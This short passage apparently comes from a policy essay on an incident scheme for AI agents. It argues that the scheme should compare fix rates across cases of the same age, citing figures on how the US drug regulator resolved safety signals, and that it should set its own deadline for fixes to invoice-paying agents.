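When the scheme reports on fixes, it should compare cases of the same age. The US drug regulator had resolved 68.5% of the 603 safety signals in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals*, and 93% of those at least three years old. A single percentage would make a scheme with many new cases look slow. Three years would be far too long to wait for a fix to an agent that pays invoices every day, so the scheme should set its own deadline and publish the share of fixes that passed their test by then.
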